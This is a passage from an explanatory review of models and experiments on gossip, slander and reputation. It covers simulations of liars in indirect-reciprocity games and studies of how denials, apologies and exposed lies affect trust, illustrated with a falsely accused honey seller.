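The norm matters so much because it determines how a lie about one agent affects the labels of those who deal with it. Suppose a liar has convinced half the population that the honey seller is bad. Under stern-judging, anyone who then helps the seller looks bad to those who believe the lie, and anyone who refuses looks bad to everyone else, so one wrong label produces more. Under scoring, a donor who believes the lie and refuses to help the seller earns a bad label from everyone, including others who believe it. According to Számadó and colleagues, simple-standing and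 shunning do better because a donor's treatment of a bad recipient doesn't affect the donor's label under these norms. People who believe the lie therefore don't reward others for turning the seller away.

#### Nothing rewards an honest report

The researchers trace the collapse to a feature that this model shares with most models of indirect reciprocity. Making a report, true or false, neither raises nor lowers the speaker's payoff. Selection therefore favours some ways of treating recipients over others but doesn't act on reporting, and the shares of the four reporting strategies drift at random. At the end of the runs, the distribution of these strategies looked random, and the most common way of treating others was to refuse everyone.

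If the dishonest 20% divide evenly among their three strategies, about 13% of first-hand reports on a good agent are false at the start. If all four strategies became equally common, half of all reports would be false, and labels would contain no information. At b = 3, the population only has to drift from 13% to 33% false reports to cross the threshold. Honest agents speed this up by passing on in good faith what liars told them.

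Liars also stop the population from settling on the truth. When everyone reports honestly, one opinion about an agent eventually takes over, and if mistakes are rare, it is nearly always the correct one. Számadó and colleagues calculate that this takes about 67 conversations on average with 100 agents and a 2% error rate. But an inverted reporter who hears that the seller is good tells the next listener that it is bad. This happens more often when more people think well of the seller, so the rarer opinion keeps spreading and neither ever disappears.

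The agents in this model have no grudges or competitors, and the liars gain nothing by lying. Cooperation still collapses, because no agent has a reason to tell the truth. The model is therefore a poor match for a rival's slander campaign, but its result is worrying for an always-honest agent because it suggests that indifference among the people passing on reports might be enough to make cooperation collapse.

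### What would bring cooperation back

In signalling theory, three things can keep speakers honest: an interest shared with the listener, a penalty for lying, or listeners who can check. Számadó and colleagues argue that the standard model rules out all three. Its speakers don't meet their listeners again, lying carries no penalty, and the population is so large that no agent can follow enough encounters to catch a liar. Even if one agent did catch a liar and told the others, they would need a reason to believe its report.

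#### Giving speakers an interest

The stakes model by Wu and colleagues, in which a gossiper's payoff depends on how the listener and the target do, gives speakers the interest that the donation game lacks. They applied it to four games, one of which, the helping game, is close to the donation game. The listener can pay c to give the target b. Telling the truth about a cooperative target leads to help, so a speaker gains from it if

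V(target) × b > V(listener) × c

Telling the truth about an uncooperative target prevents help, so the speaker gains from it if the inequality is reversed. A rival of the target who doesn't care about the listener has a negative V(target) and a V(listener) of zero. This speaker does best by calling the target bad whether or not the target is cooperative, which is the always-unfavourable strategy from the table above. A friend of the target does best by always calling it good. Even someone who cares only about the listener calls every target bad, because helping leaves the listener worse off.

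The two conditions are exact opposites, so a self-interested speaker's report in this game never depends on what the target is like, and listeners who understood this would learn nothing from it. Reports become more informative when the encounter benefits both sides, as an honest sale does, because a speaker who wishes both sides well then gains by telling the truth.

Speakers don't need to know the payoffs exactly to act on such interests. When Wu and colleagues added random error to the speakers' estimates, mistakes were common only when truth and lie had similar payoffs. A clear rival can see that slander is to their advantage without an exact calculation. So giving speakers a stake ends the random drift, but if many of them are rivals of the people they talk about, selection may favour slander instead.

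A report can also affect the speaker indirectly, by changing other agents' reputations and whom they later help. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to trace these effects and to choose both its gifts and its reports by the rewards they would eventually bring it. Among agents that followed fixed norms, including versions of simple-standing and stern-judging, it reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Learning methods that evaluated reports only by the rewards that happened to follow settled on the same response to everyone. This qualifies the claim that reporters have nothing at stake, since they may have a stake that is too indirect for an ordinary learner to detect. However, the agent had no rival to discredit, and all the agents around it already followed a cooperative norm.

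#### Letting listeners check

Simulations can assume cross-checking, but with people it may not work as intended. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* reports a laboratory experiment in which 234 students in Budapest played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After the first five rounds, they could also send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player, and rate their trust in one another from 0 to 100. Players earned extra money if their average rating was above that of five assigned rivals, and lost money if it was below.

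The researchers compared three versions. In one, a player could ask a second player about the same target. In another, the listener could send a message back to the speaker, as a simple stand-in for a social bond. In the control version, the second message went to someone new and could be about a new target.

| Version | Average cooperation | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41.8% | 47.9 |
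| Social bond | 40.3% | 41.8 |
| Cross-checking | 30.9% | 37.5 |

Neither mechanism sustained cooperation, which rose from 38.7% to 52.1% when gossip began, then fell to 29.6% by the last round. Cross-checking restrained negative reports about rivals when a point of reputation was worth about half a euro cent, but not when it was worth ten times as much and players had more to gain from slander.

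When players cross-checked, a second opinion on one player took the place of news about another, which may be part of the trouble. Players in the cross-checking version used 74% of their chances to gossip, compared with 95% in the control version. They also often received two contradictory reports, which may have made them warier of everyone.

However, slander did not clearly cause the decline in cooperation. In all three versions, players who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation from others, so reputations still carried useful information. Cooperation declined anyway, as it commonly does in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each version also had only four sessions, and a sad face is a very weak form of accusation.

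Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020) ran a similar experiment in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*. In some sessions, players had a fixed budget of reputation points to hand out, so giving more to one player left fewer for the others. When these points were also worth money, cooperation rose from 21.1% to 32.9% as gossip began, but the gain didn't last. Players in this version also spoke more negatively about those with high reputations than players in the other versions did. This fits the earlier worry that competitors slander whoever has the best reputation.

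#### Choosing partners and hearing a lot about them

Letting agents choose their partners and hear plenty of reports about them does restore cooperation in a simulation. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016), agents played a public goods game, where the members of a group contribute to a common pot and share the proceeds whether or not they contributed. Each group had some permanent members, who chose the others from the wider population each round, using their own experience and what they had heard. Between games, the agents had up to five phases of gossip.

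With gossip at its minimum, cooperation died out in groups of every size. It also died out in groups of four when all the members were permanent and nobody could refuse a partner. When half the places were open, cooperators needed two phases of gossip to win in groups of 20 and five in groups of four. Cooperation became more fragile when the researchers restricted gossip to agents who thought well of each other, which suggests that even gossip from defectors can be useful.

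Giardini and Vilone then let listeners mishear reports. In an exclusion error, a listener takes a good report for a bad one, which has the same effect on the target as a successful slander. In an inclusion error, a listener takes a bad report for a good one. Groups of four withstood exclusion errors until listeners misheard nearly half of all good reports, and in groups of 20 cooperators still took over. Inclusion errors did more harm because they let defectors into group after group, and both kinds of error together did the most. Giardini and Vilone conclude that groups should decide doubtful cases against the accused, which reverses the legal maxim.

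This advice helps the group but harms the accused. The simulations measure cooperation over the whole population, which can survive even when honest agents like the honey seller are excluded from groups that would have benefited from them.

The errors are also random, at a frequency the researchers set. Their randomness is probably why more gossip helps. If five independent reports on an honest agent each have a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But a competitor who is behind all five can make the majority wrong at will. Giardini and Vilone say they left out malicious gossip, partly because a study of everyday conversations had found little of it. Their result therefore shows that partner choice and plentiful reports can save cooperation from mistakes, but none of these studies shows the same for slander by rivals.

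#### Agents that learn

In more recent simulations, agents learn by trial and error how to treat each other, and these simulations often go back to assuming that reports are honest. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) found that learning agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma when they had reputations, and defected consistently when they didn't. The agents received a direct reward for being well thought of, and they always passed on their true opinions. Wu lists false assessments of competitors as a question for later work.

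In that model, opinions run from −1 to 1, and each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion of another with the average among those it can hear. Suppose that 13 of 14 agents rate the honey seller at 0.9 and the last, a competitor, always says −1. After one round of averaging, the seller's rating is still 0.76. But the 13 honest agents then pass on the lowered figure while the competitor keeps saying −1, and if nobody observes the seller in the meantime, its rating is below zero after nine rounds. Fresh observations would push the rating back up, so how well a seller withstands one persistent accuser would depend on how often others see it at work.

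In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) built agents that learn how to assign a partner a reputation from their neighbours' opinions and their own last two encounters with that partner. Training pulls each agent's opinions towards the average among its neighbours, but an agent that has just dealt with a partner can go by what it saw instead. A buyer who worked this way and had just opened a good jar could disregard the competitor's opinion of the seller. A buyer who had never bought from the seller would have only the neighbours' opinions to go on, including the competitor's.

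### When the most honest agent is the one nobody believes

A listener can also check whether a report sounds like a lie, but this can work against honest speakers, even though it seems an obvious protection against slander. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models agents who talk only about how honest they all are and try to seem as honest as possible. Most runs have three agents. Black makes honest statements 97% of the time, cyan 80% and red 27%.

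In each round, every agent starts one conversation. It picks a partner and a topic, which can be a third agent, the partner or itself, and the two exchange opinions on that topic. An agent stores its opinion of another as a count of honest statements and a count of lies, as in the Beta model. An agent speaking honestly passes on these counts unchanged. A lying agent reports what it thinks the listener already believes, shifted slightly upwards for itself and its friends and downwards for its enemies. An agent's friends are those who have recently spoken better of it than the others have, and its enemies are those who have spoken worse.

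#### How the agents judge a message

A listener can tell at once whether a message is honest in two cases. One lie in ten makes the speaker "blush", which reveals the lie, and a speaker who says something worse about itself than the listener believed must be telling the truth. In all other cases, an ordinary agent relies on the speaker's reputation and on surprise, which is how far accepting the message would move the agent's own opinion. The agent compares this surprise with the median for the last ten messages it received. The further the surprise is outside the usual range, the more the agent suspects a lie.

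A simplified version of the formulas, with invented numbers, shows the logic. Suppose the speaker has a reputation of 0.8, so the odds that any given statement is honest are 4 to 1. If a lie is four times as likely as an honest statement to produce a message this surprising, the odds drop to 1 to 1. The listener then gives the message half its weight and counts roughly half a lie against the speaker. Once such messages have lowered the speaker's reputation to 0.6, the listener gives the same message only a 27% chance of being true. Disagreeing with the listener therefore lowers the speaker's reputation, which makes its next disagreement look even more like a lie.

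#### The Cassandra syndrome

Enßlin and colleagues ran this set-up a hundred times with all three agents using ordinary strategies.

| Agent | Share of honest statements | Average reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.97 | about 0.65 |
| Cyan | 0.80 | about 0.70 |
| Red | 0.27 | about 0.20 |

Black is the most honest of the three, but cyan has a slightly better reputation on average. Black's average also hides two very different outcomes, since its reputation is most often either near 0.93, close to what it deserves, or near 0.33, about what you would expect for a habitual liar. The researchers call the second outcome the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

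Ordinary agents in these runs lie about their enemies, but none of them sets out to attack black. Black loses trust because the others are suspicious of statements that surprise them. Suppose the group wrongly believes that cyan is honest only half the time, while black has good evidence that the figure is 80%. Black says 80%, which surprises the listener. Red, who wants to damage cyan's reputation, says 45%, which is close to what the listener already thinks. The listener believes red and trusts black less. An honest agent can report only its own opinion, so its reports can sound like lies when the rest of the group has drifted away from the truth.

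Black could avoid this by repeating what others believe, but that would be lying. The honey seller is in the same position when it has to contradict buyers who are sure everyone adds a little syrup.

The syndrome weakens when statements in the group vary wildly, because agents get used to surprising messages and stop treating disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. This helps agent black a little when its reputation is already low, but liars also benefit from the confusion.

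#### Adding an attacker

In another set of runs, red used a strategy the researchers call destructive. It lied in every statement, never blushed, sought out the most trusted listeners and talked mostly about its enemies. It also tracked what each listener believed so it could tailor its lies.

Red's average reputation rose to 0.45, from 0.20 when it was an ordinary agent. Most of this gain came from lying all the time, since a red that lied in every statement without singling out its enemies reached 0.40. The attacks mainly damaged black and cyan, which now both had a high chance of ending up with no reputation at all. Red often came out ahead of them without ever being highly regarded itself, which is enough for a competitor who only needs buyers to prefer its honey.

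The strategy partly protects red because it says little about itself and so makes few boasts that could arouse suspicion. In one run, however, red ruined cyan's reputation early on with a concentrated attack, then made claims so extreme that the others stopped believing them. Over the hundred runs, red's reputation slowly declined, and it increasingly believed its own lies about the other two.

The agents store a separate opinion of each agent, so they cannot remember that one of two agents must be lying. This weakness matters when an accused agent answers back. If red and black call each other liars, a listener can adjust its opinion of each, but it can't keep the question open until it gets evidence that would settle it. Real buyers can, at least if they are paying attention.

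Repeating extreme claims can also make listeners less sceptical. Enßlin and colleagues had red repeatedly tell three absolutely honest listeners that it was almost perfectly honest. The two who doubted red at the start initially trusted it even less. After five rounds, though, the repetition had raised their idea of a normal amount of surprise, and they began to believe red, the most sceptical one most of all. Their trust faded again once they learned nothing new from the claim. Red was praising itself rather than slandering anyone, but repeated wild accusations could raise listeners' idea of normal surprise in the same way.

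Letting the three listeners share information protected two of them, who came to trust each other and distrust red. The third lost their trust and was misled by the propaganda more than it had been alone. The group did better when this third listener used a more sophisticated test, asking whether a message looked more like the speaker's real opinion or a lie tailored to the listener. It eventually recognized red's deception and convinced the other two.

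#### How far to trust the result

The dynamics are chaotic, so small changes can make a run turn out quite differently, and Enßlin and colleagues say they can't fully answer how far the results depend on their assumptions. They describe the strategies as ad hoc choices and their numerical results as possible scenarios rather than proofs. They also simulated groups of four and five, adding agents that were honest about a third of the time. The special strategies still gave an advantage, but a smaller one, and some patterns found with three agents were no longer visible.

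The simulation has only three agents, so when black disagrees with the other two it is always outnumbered, and no fourth agent has independent evidence to support it. The agents can also talk only about each other's honesty, so they can't check a claim by direct inspection. Black's two reputations, near 0.93 and 0.33, are best read as a demonstration that an honest speaker can fail a sensible-looking test for lies. The simulation can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a real market.

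## Experiments comparing denied accusations with exposed lies

Researchers running a simulation choose how suspicious the listeners are, so measuring real suspicion requires experiments. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked students how much they trusted a fictional job applicant accused of filing a false tax return. At first, the unproven accusation reduced their trust about as much as proof of guilt did. After she denied it, the loss of trust was less than a third as large, and it disappeared when an investigation cleared her. Other experiments had less encouraging results for innocent people.

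### The accused accountant

The students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of an applicant's interview. Near the end, the recruiter brings up hearsay from the applicant's last firm, where people accuse her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. In half of the videos, they say she didn't know the tax rules, which is a charge of incompetence. In the other half, they say she did it on purpose, which is a charge of dishonesty and close to what the competitor says about the honey seller.

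In a pilot study, 71 students rated the applicant just before the accusation and just after it, before she could answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, the charge of dishonesty lowered their ratings of her integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 and their willingness to hire her from 4.84 to 2.00. They also thought her less competent. The researchers suspect that stopping the video at the accusation left students wondering what else was coming, which may have lowered the ratings further. In a similar pilot in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), 15 students heard the charge of dishonesty, and their ratings of her integrity fell from 4.93 to 2.93.

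In the first main study, 200 other students also saw her answer. She either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or called the charge false and blamed office politics. In the second, 444 students saw the same videos and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had audited her files and found her innocent or guilty. In each cell below, the first number is her perceived integrity and the second is students' willingness to hire her.

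| Charge and answer | No ruling | Found innocent | Found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty, denied | 4.39 / 4.45 | 5.30 / 5.67 | 2.72 / 2.82 |
| Dishonesty, apologised | 2.73 / 3.57 | 3.39 / 4.38 | 2.63 / 4.07 |
| Incompetence, denied | 4.27 / 4.22 | 5.07 / 5.31 | 2.62 / 2.85 |
| Incompetence, apologised | 5.32 / 4.56 | 5.34 / 5.20 | 4.60 / 4.21 |

When there was no ruling on the accusation, a woman accused of dishonesty regained about three quarters of her lost integrity rating by denying it, and about a fifth by apologising. When she was accused of incompetence, an apology worked better than a denial.

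Kim and colleagues explain the reversal by how people judge character. Most people assume that an honest person never cheats and that a dishonest person cheats only when they gain from it, so they treat one dishonest act as stronger evidence of character than one honest act. When judging ability, they give more weight to a success than to a failure, because a good accountant can have a bad day but a poor one can't produce excellent work. People are therefore willing to believe someone who apologizes for incompetence and promises to do better, whereas an apology for dishonesty confirms to them that the person is dishonest.

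When the competitor accuses the honey seller of adding syrup, a truthful denial is also the most effective answer. When the accusation is carelessness, such as letting a barrel ferment, denial works less well than an apology. The applicant who denied incompetence scored a full point lower on integrity than the one who apologised for it. An always-honest seller that made no mistake can't gain that point, because it can't truthfully apologise for one.

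### When an investigation settles the matter

After the applicant denied dishonesty and the board cleared her, students rated her 5.30 for integrity and 5.67 for hiring. Both ratings are higher than those the pilot students gave her before anyone had accused her. The difference may mean nothing, because the pilot students were a different group and had seen less of the interview. But the audit may also have raised her ratings, because it gave students an official finding that her files were in order, while the pilot students had only her manner and her CV to go on.

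Clearing her helped much less if she had apologised. Her integrity rating was then only 3.39, presumably because the ruling meant her confession had been false. An always-honest agent avoids this risk because it would never confess to something it knew it had not done.

When the board upheld a charge of incompetence, the applicant had made the same mistake whether she apologised or denied it, so comparing the two responses gives an unusually clean measure of the damage done by a lie. She scored 4.60 for integrity if she apologised and 2.62 if she denied the charge. The false denial also lowered willingness to hire her by more than a point. When the charge was dishonesty, a false denial did no further damage to her perceived integrity, which was already about as low as it would go, but students were still much less willing to hire her than if she had confessed (2.82 against 4.07).

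These results also apply to honest mistakes. Suppose the honey seller's supplier diluted a barrel, and the seller admits that the label was wrong. If buyers accept that it was a mistake, the seller is in the position of the applicant who scored 4.60. If they think it was deliberate, the seller is in the position of the applicant who scored 2.63, even though the error in the tax return was the same in both videos. A competitor who can't invent a scandal may therefore do nearly as well by describing a mistake as fraud.

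Compared with the pilot's perceived integrity score of 5.11, the applicant who denied dishonesty and never got a ruling scored 0.72 lower, and the one who denied it and turned out to be guilty scored 2.39 lower. The drop from the unresolved accusation was therefore about 30% as large as the drop from the proven one. On the hiring question, it was about 19% as large.

The conditions for clearing her name were close to ideal. An official body issued the ruling, and every student learned of it within minutes of the accusation, before they had spent long suspecting her. A seller's customers may hear a laboratory result months after the rumour, or never. If only a quarter of the people who heard the accusation also learned of the ruling, the average integrity rating in this experiment would be about 4.6 instead of 5.30. Her accusers also had no obvious stake in her failure, and the ruling left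 open whether they had lied or been mistaken. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an audience learns that a rival made the story up.

### Silence and anger

Sometimes an honest agent can't give a full answer, as when the honey seller may have signed a contract that keeps its suppliers' names secret. Ferrin and colleagues tested this by adding a third reply to the interview, in which the applicant said she would neither confirm nor deny the charge because the details should stay between her and her former firm.

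A group of 102 graduate students rated the applicant's integrity at 4.41 when she denied the accusation of dishonesty, 3.57 when she declined to answer and 2.22 when she apologised. On hiring, she scored 4.29 for a denial, but declining to answer (3.29) was hardly better than apologising (3.06). Ferrin and colleagues draw on work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people tend to believe a claim as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards if they have the time and a reason. Unlike silence, a denial gives people a reason to reject the accusation.

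Their second study found less benefit from denial. In it, 241 students in Singapore saw news reports about a chief executive who had asked his staff to take a 10% pay cut and promised to give up preferred stock worth about 10% of his own pay. A newspaper then quoted anonymous insiders who said that he had received the stock and had known when he made the promise that the company couldn't take it back. Students rated his integrity at 2.81 when he denied this, 2.49 when he wouldn't comment and 2.27 when he apologised. The difference between denying and not commenting could have been due to chance, and students were equally willing to rely on him after either response.

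The researchers didn't measure trust in the executive before the accusation, so we can't tell how much he lost. But his trust rating of 2.81 after a denial is close to the accountant's 2.72 when the board found her guilty, and far below her 4.39 when she denied an unproven charge. The difference might be because the newspaper story was more detailed than the gossip about the accountant, because it involved a broken promise, or because its victims were ordinary employees. The 30% figure from the accountant's case is therefore probably near the favourable end of the range.

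Students gave the executive's refusal to comment a median rating of 4.33 out of 7 for legitimacy and appropriateness, slightly above the midpoint, but the refusal didn't make them trust him more.

The tone of a denial matters too. *Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) found that people take an angry response to an accusation as a sign of guilt. The observers were 4,983 members of online panels and 136 professionals, including fraud investigators and auditors. The researchers also studied the accused, in samples of 230 students and 401 online participants, and found that false accusations made people angrier than accurate ones did. Observers therefore mistook a sign of innocence for a sign of guilt. Staying silent didn't make suspects look innocent either.

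The researchers add in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that guilty people might sometimes feign anger, or feel it because they think the process is unfair. The researchers saw no evidence of this in their own studies. If buyers did learn to read anger as innocence, liars would have a reason to act offended. For now, a falsely accused seller does better to stay calm, which it can do without saying anything untrue.

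The experiments tested only explicit accusations, not innuendo, such as a competitor asking in public why a rival's honey is so cheap. An honest seller may find such a question harder to answer because it contains no false statement to deny.

### When the audience talks it over

Buyers also discuss what they have heard. In *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012) showed the accountant's interview to students, who rated her twice, once alone and once as a group of three to six that had first talked for five minutes. Half rated her alone first, and the rest started with the group rating. The analysis covers 142 groups.

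In the first ratings alone, groups gave her 3.87 for integrity and individuals gave her 4.42, averaged over both charges and both answers. Groups were also less willing to hire her. The difference came from the arguments that members raised for and against her, not from pressure to conform.

The groups were harsher than individuals mainly when she had given the less effective answer, such as an apology for dishonesty. When she denied dishonesty or apologised for incompetence, groups and individuals didn't differ significantly. So a honey seller who denies adding syrup may have little more to fear from buyers who discuss the accusation with each other, but one who truthfully denies carelessness may be judged more harshly by them.

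Group opinions also lasted longer than individual ones. Students who first judged her alone later adopted the group's harsher view, but those who first judged her in a group kept that view when they rated her alone afterwards. They gave her 3.86 for integrity, compared with 4.39 from students who hadn't yet discussed her. An accused seller may therefore benefit from reaching its customers before they talk to each other.

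### Denial works for the guilty too

The students who watched the accountant deny dishonesty couldn't know whether she was telling the truth. Her score of 4.39 therefore applies equally to an innocent applicant and a guilty one who hasn't been caught. According to theory, a bare denial provides little information about who is honest, but people in the experiments rewarded it anyway.

People trust a company more after a denial than after an apology, even when the evidence of guilt is strong. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) had 282 students in Sweden read newspaper articles about an invented energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, investigators were still at work and the officials denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden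 camera had filmed an official accepting a bribe from one of the company's executives. Two days later in the story, the company either apologised or denied everything.

| Evidence and answer | Perceived integrity | Willingness to trust the company |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, denied | 3.59 | 3.14 |
| Weak, apologised | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| Strong, denied | 3.16 | 2.61 |
| Strong, apologised | 2.43 | 2.46 |

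The researchers had expected an apology to work better than a denial against the film. But students rated the company's integrity higher after a denial, and they were about equally willing to trust it after either answer. The researchers offer several possible reasons. Students rated the strong evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so many of them still had doubts. The company's denial was short and confident and contained nothing they could check. Swedes may also find it hard to believe that a Swedish company pays bribes.

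This result also hurts honest companies. A company that denied a charge backed by weak evidence scored only 0.43 higher for integrity than one that denied a charge backed by a film, so an innocent company gains rather little when the evidence against it is weak.

Fuoli and colleagues also suggest why Bradford and Garrett's 1995 study found apology to be the better response. Its scenario was a product-safety accident, which looks more like incompetence than dishonesty, and the company's apology came with an offer to pay medical bills.

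The accuser wasn't a competitor in either the accountant's or the energy company's case. An older experiment by Sigal and others, which Kim and colleagues describe, comes closer to slander by a rival. Participants watched a staged debate in which one political candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes and seemed more honest after denying the charge than after apologising.

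#### When a guilty person should confess

The accountant's scores allow a rough calculation of when lying about one's guilt pays. Let d be the exposure rate, here the chance that an investigation proves the applicant guilty after she has answered. If she denies dishonesty, the willingness to hire her will on average be

4.45(1 − d) + 2.82d

and if she apologises, it will be

3.57(1 − d) + 4.07d

The two are equal when d is about 41%. Below that, a guilty applicant who wants the job should deny everything. If she cares only about how honest she seems, she should deny it whatever d is, since denial gives the higher integrity rating even when the board finds her guilty. (The calculation combines scores from two groups of students, so the 41% is approximate.)

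It also shows how much an honest applicant gains from an investigation. Without one, innocent and guilty applicants who deny the accusation both get 4.45. With a 50% chance of a correct ruling, the innocent applicant can expect about 5.1 and the guilty one about 3.6.

An audience also can't rely on how sincere a denial sounds. In *Denial and Empathy* (2019), 240 students imagined confronting a boss who had done something dishonest. Denying it gave him no overall advantage over apologising. But a denial that showed sympathy for the student's feelings earned a higher integrity rating than a cold one, while sympathy made no significant difference to an apology. Even the sympathetic denial averaged only 2.30 out of 7, but the students knew he was guilty. A sympathetic denial might help a guilty seller more if customers don't know the facts.

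### Trust after an exposed lie

A lie usually comes with another offence, such as diluting honey or failing to repay money, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost trust is due to the lie itself. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) separated the two using a game that 262 participants, most aged 19 to 22, played for money.

In each of seven rounds, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Money passed on tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was in fact following a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Participants learned the partner's decision even in rounds when they kept their money.

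The partner made the same two selfish decisions with every participant, but also sent false messages to half of them. Before the first round, the partner promised to return $12 if they passed, and before the second, promised to really do so this time. Before the third round, participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9 from then on, an apology, both, or neither.

Participants had to pass all $6 or none of it, so Schweitzer and colleagues measured trust by the share who passed the money. The table gives their model's estimates, in percentage points. The second column compares deceived and undeceived participants who received no promise or apology, and the last two columns show the effect of a promise alone.

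| Round | Effect of the lies | Effect of a promise without earlier lies | Effect of a promise after the lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +35 | not yet sent | not yet sent |
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |
| Long run (projected) | −37 | 0 | +8 |

The lies worked at first, making deceived participants more willing to pass in the second round. By the third, their trust had fallen to the same level as everyone else's. That level was low, which left limited room for a difference. A promise raised passing by 58 percentage points, so at most 42% of undeceived participants can have been passing without one. The groups differed only after that, while the partner was behaving well. Participants who had experienced only selfishness resumed passing as they saw the $9 returns, but fewer of those who had also been lied to did so, and the model predicts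 that many never would.

The lies did their lasting harm by making later good behaviour less convincing. They also made promises much less effective in the third round, when they were most needed: a promise raised passing by only 7 points, compared with the 58 points it would have added without the lies.

An apology on its own changed the rate of passing by at most 7 percentage points, whether or not the partner had lied earlier. The partner apologised for trying to take so much and didn't mention the false messages, so a fuller confession might have done more. Among participants who received the apology, those the partner had deceived were still about 33 percentage points less likely to pass in round six.

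Buyers' trust in a falsely accused seller may not recover as the undeceived participants' trust did, even though the seller has plenty of good behaviour to show. A buyer who believes the accusation thinks the seller has lied, and may discount its later conduct as the deceived participants did. Participants in the game also saw their partner's decision even when they kept their money, whereas a customer who has stopped buying from the honey seller never finds out what was in the jars.

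### Accusations and exposed lies compared

The next table sets the findings side by side. Integrity ratings are out of 7 and refer to the accountant accused of dishonesty.

| Case | Initial loss | Level after the answer or ruling | Recovery with time | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused, unresolved | From 5.11 to 2.14 (Kim and colleagues); from 4.93 to 2.93 (Ferrin and colleagues) | 4.39 after a denial; 3.57 after a refusal to comment | No direct evidence | Denial, though it did little for the chief executive |
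| Accused, cleared | Same accusation as above | 5.30 after a denial; 3.39 after a false confession | No direct evidence | An official ruling that agrees with the denial |
| Lie exposed and admitted | Passing fell 35 points further than after selfish acts alone (Schweitzer and colleagues) | 2.63 | Passing still 33 points lower in round six, despite good conduct and an apology | Confession, for being hired; good conduct, in part |
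| Lie exposed and denied | No direct evidence | 2.72 | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

The largest gap in the evidence is whether a falsely accused agent regains trust. Kim and colleagues, Ferrin and colleagues, and Fuoli and colleagues all collected ratings within one sitting, so their experiments can't show whether suspicion fades or hardens over months.

The losses in the table are also in different units, and a point on an integrity scale doesn't convert into a share of participants who pass $6. The students who judged the accountant had nothing at stake and were judging a lie told to someone else, while the players in the trust game read the lies themselves and could lose real money by believing them. Even the accountant's scores come from a different group of students at each stage. A better test would randomly assign people to hear a false accusation or discover a real lie,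 then follow both groups on the same measure.

With those reservations, the experiments suggest that the earlier payoff model overstated the harm from slander by assuming that a false accusation, like an exposed lie, destroys all of a seller's good standing. The accountant's integrity ratings would suggest that an accusation instead takes away 30% of the income that good standing brings. If so, and if an exposed lie still takes all of that income and 5% of honest sellers face an accusation each period, the largest gain from a lie for which honesty is still more profitable rises from 23.1 to 36.4. Without slander, it would be 47.5.

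This treats ratings as if they were sales, which understates how much the accusation could hurt the seller. The students rated one applicant with no rival for the job, so they could think slightly less of her and still hire her. A shopper choosing between two similar jars may buy the rival's because of the same small doubt.

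## Experiments on lying by rivals and belief by listeners

Unlike the colleagues who accused the accountant, a competitor of the honey seller has something obvious to gain from making an accusation. The danger from such a competitor depends on how often rivals lie and how much listeners believe them. Few experiments measure either. Giardini and colleagues note that most experiments on gossip study only the threat of gossip or give participants no incentive to lie. The exceptions include three experiments by Kim Peters and Miguel Fonseca and two by researchers in Amsterdam.

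### How often people lie about each other

Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, had 320 people in Australia play 20 rounds of a trust game in groups of 16. In each round, an investor had 10 tokens and could send any number to a trustee. The tokens sent were tripled, and the trustee decided how many to return. The investor then wrote to the trustee's next investor, stating how many tokens they had sent and how many they got back. Trustees knew about these messages but never saw them. The researchers called trustees trustworthy if they returned at least a third of what they received, because the investor then lost nothing by trusting them.

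In half of the groups, investors competed in two teams, and each member of the higher-earning team won 5 Australian dollars. Competing investors lied in 20% of their messages to team-mates and 43% of their messages to rivals. Without competition, investors lied in about 20% of their messages, regardless of who read them. Across messages to both team-mates and rivals, competition raised the rate of lying by 63%.

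Many of these lies were not slander. A lie can make the trustee look better or worse, and the trustee may or may not have deserved it:

| The message makes the trustee look | Trustworthy trustee | Untrustworthy trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Exaggerated praise | False praise |
| Worse | False blame | Exaggerated blame |

Only false blame resembles what the competitor does to the honey seller. In rounds where the investor had sent something, there were 341 unfavourable lies and 171 favourable ones. The 341 include exaggerated blame, so at most about a fifth of the messages about trustworthy trustees can have been false blame. On average, an unfavourable lie turned a return of 8.68 tokens into one of 3.38. (In a corrigendum, Peters and Fonseca left 40 lies about trustees who had received nothing out of this classification, because it was unclear whether they made the trustee look better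 or worse.)

Investors said they used false praise and false blame to hurt the reader, who would waste tokens on a cheat or miss a good partner. They said they exaggerated to help the reader or to give trustees what they deserved. One investor described sending 5 tokens and getting 3 back, then telling team-mates that 10 were sent and none came back, so that they wouldn't send any. The rival in this experiment was therefore the reader of the message, and a trustworthy trustee who was falsely blamed was not the intended target.

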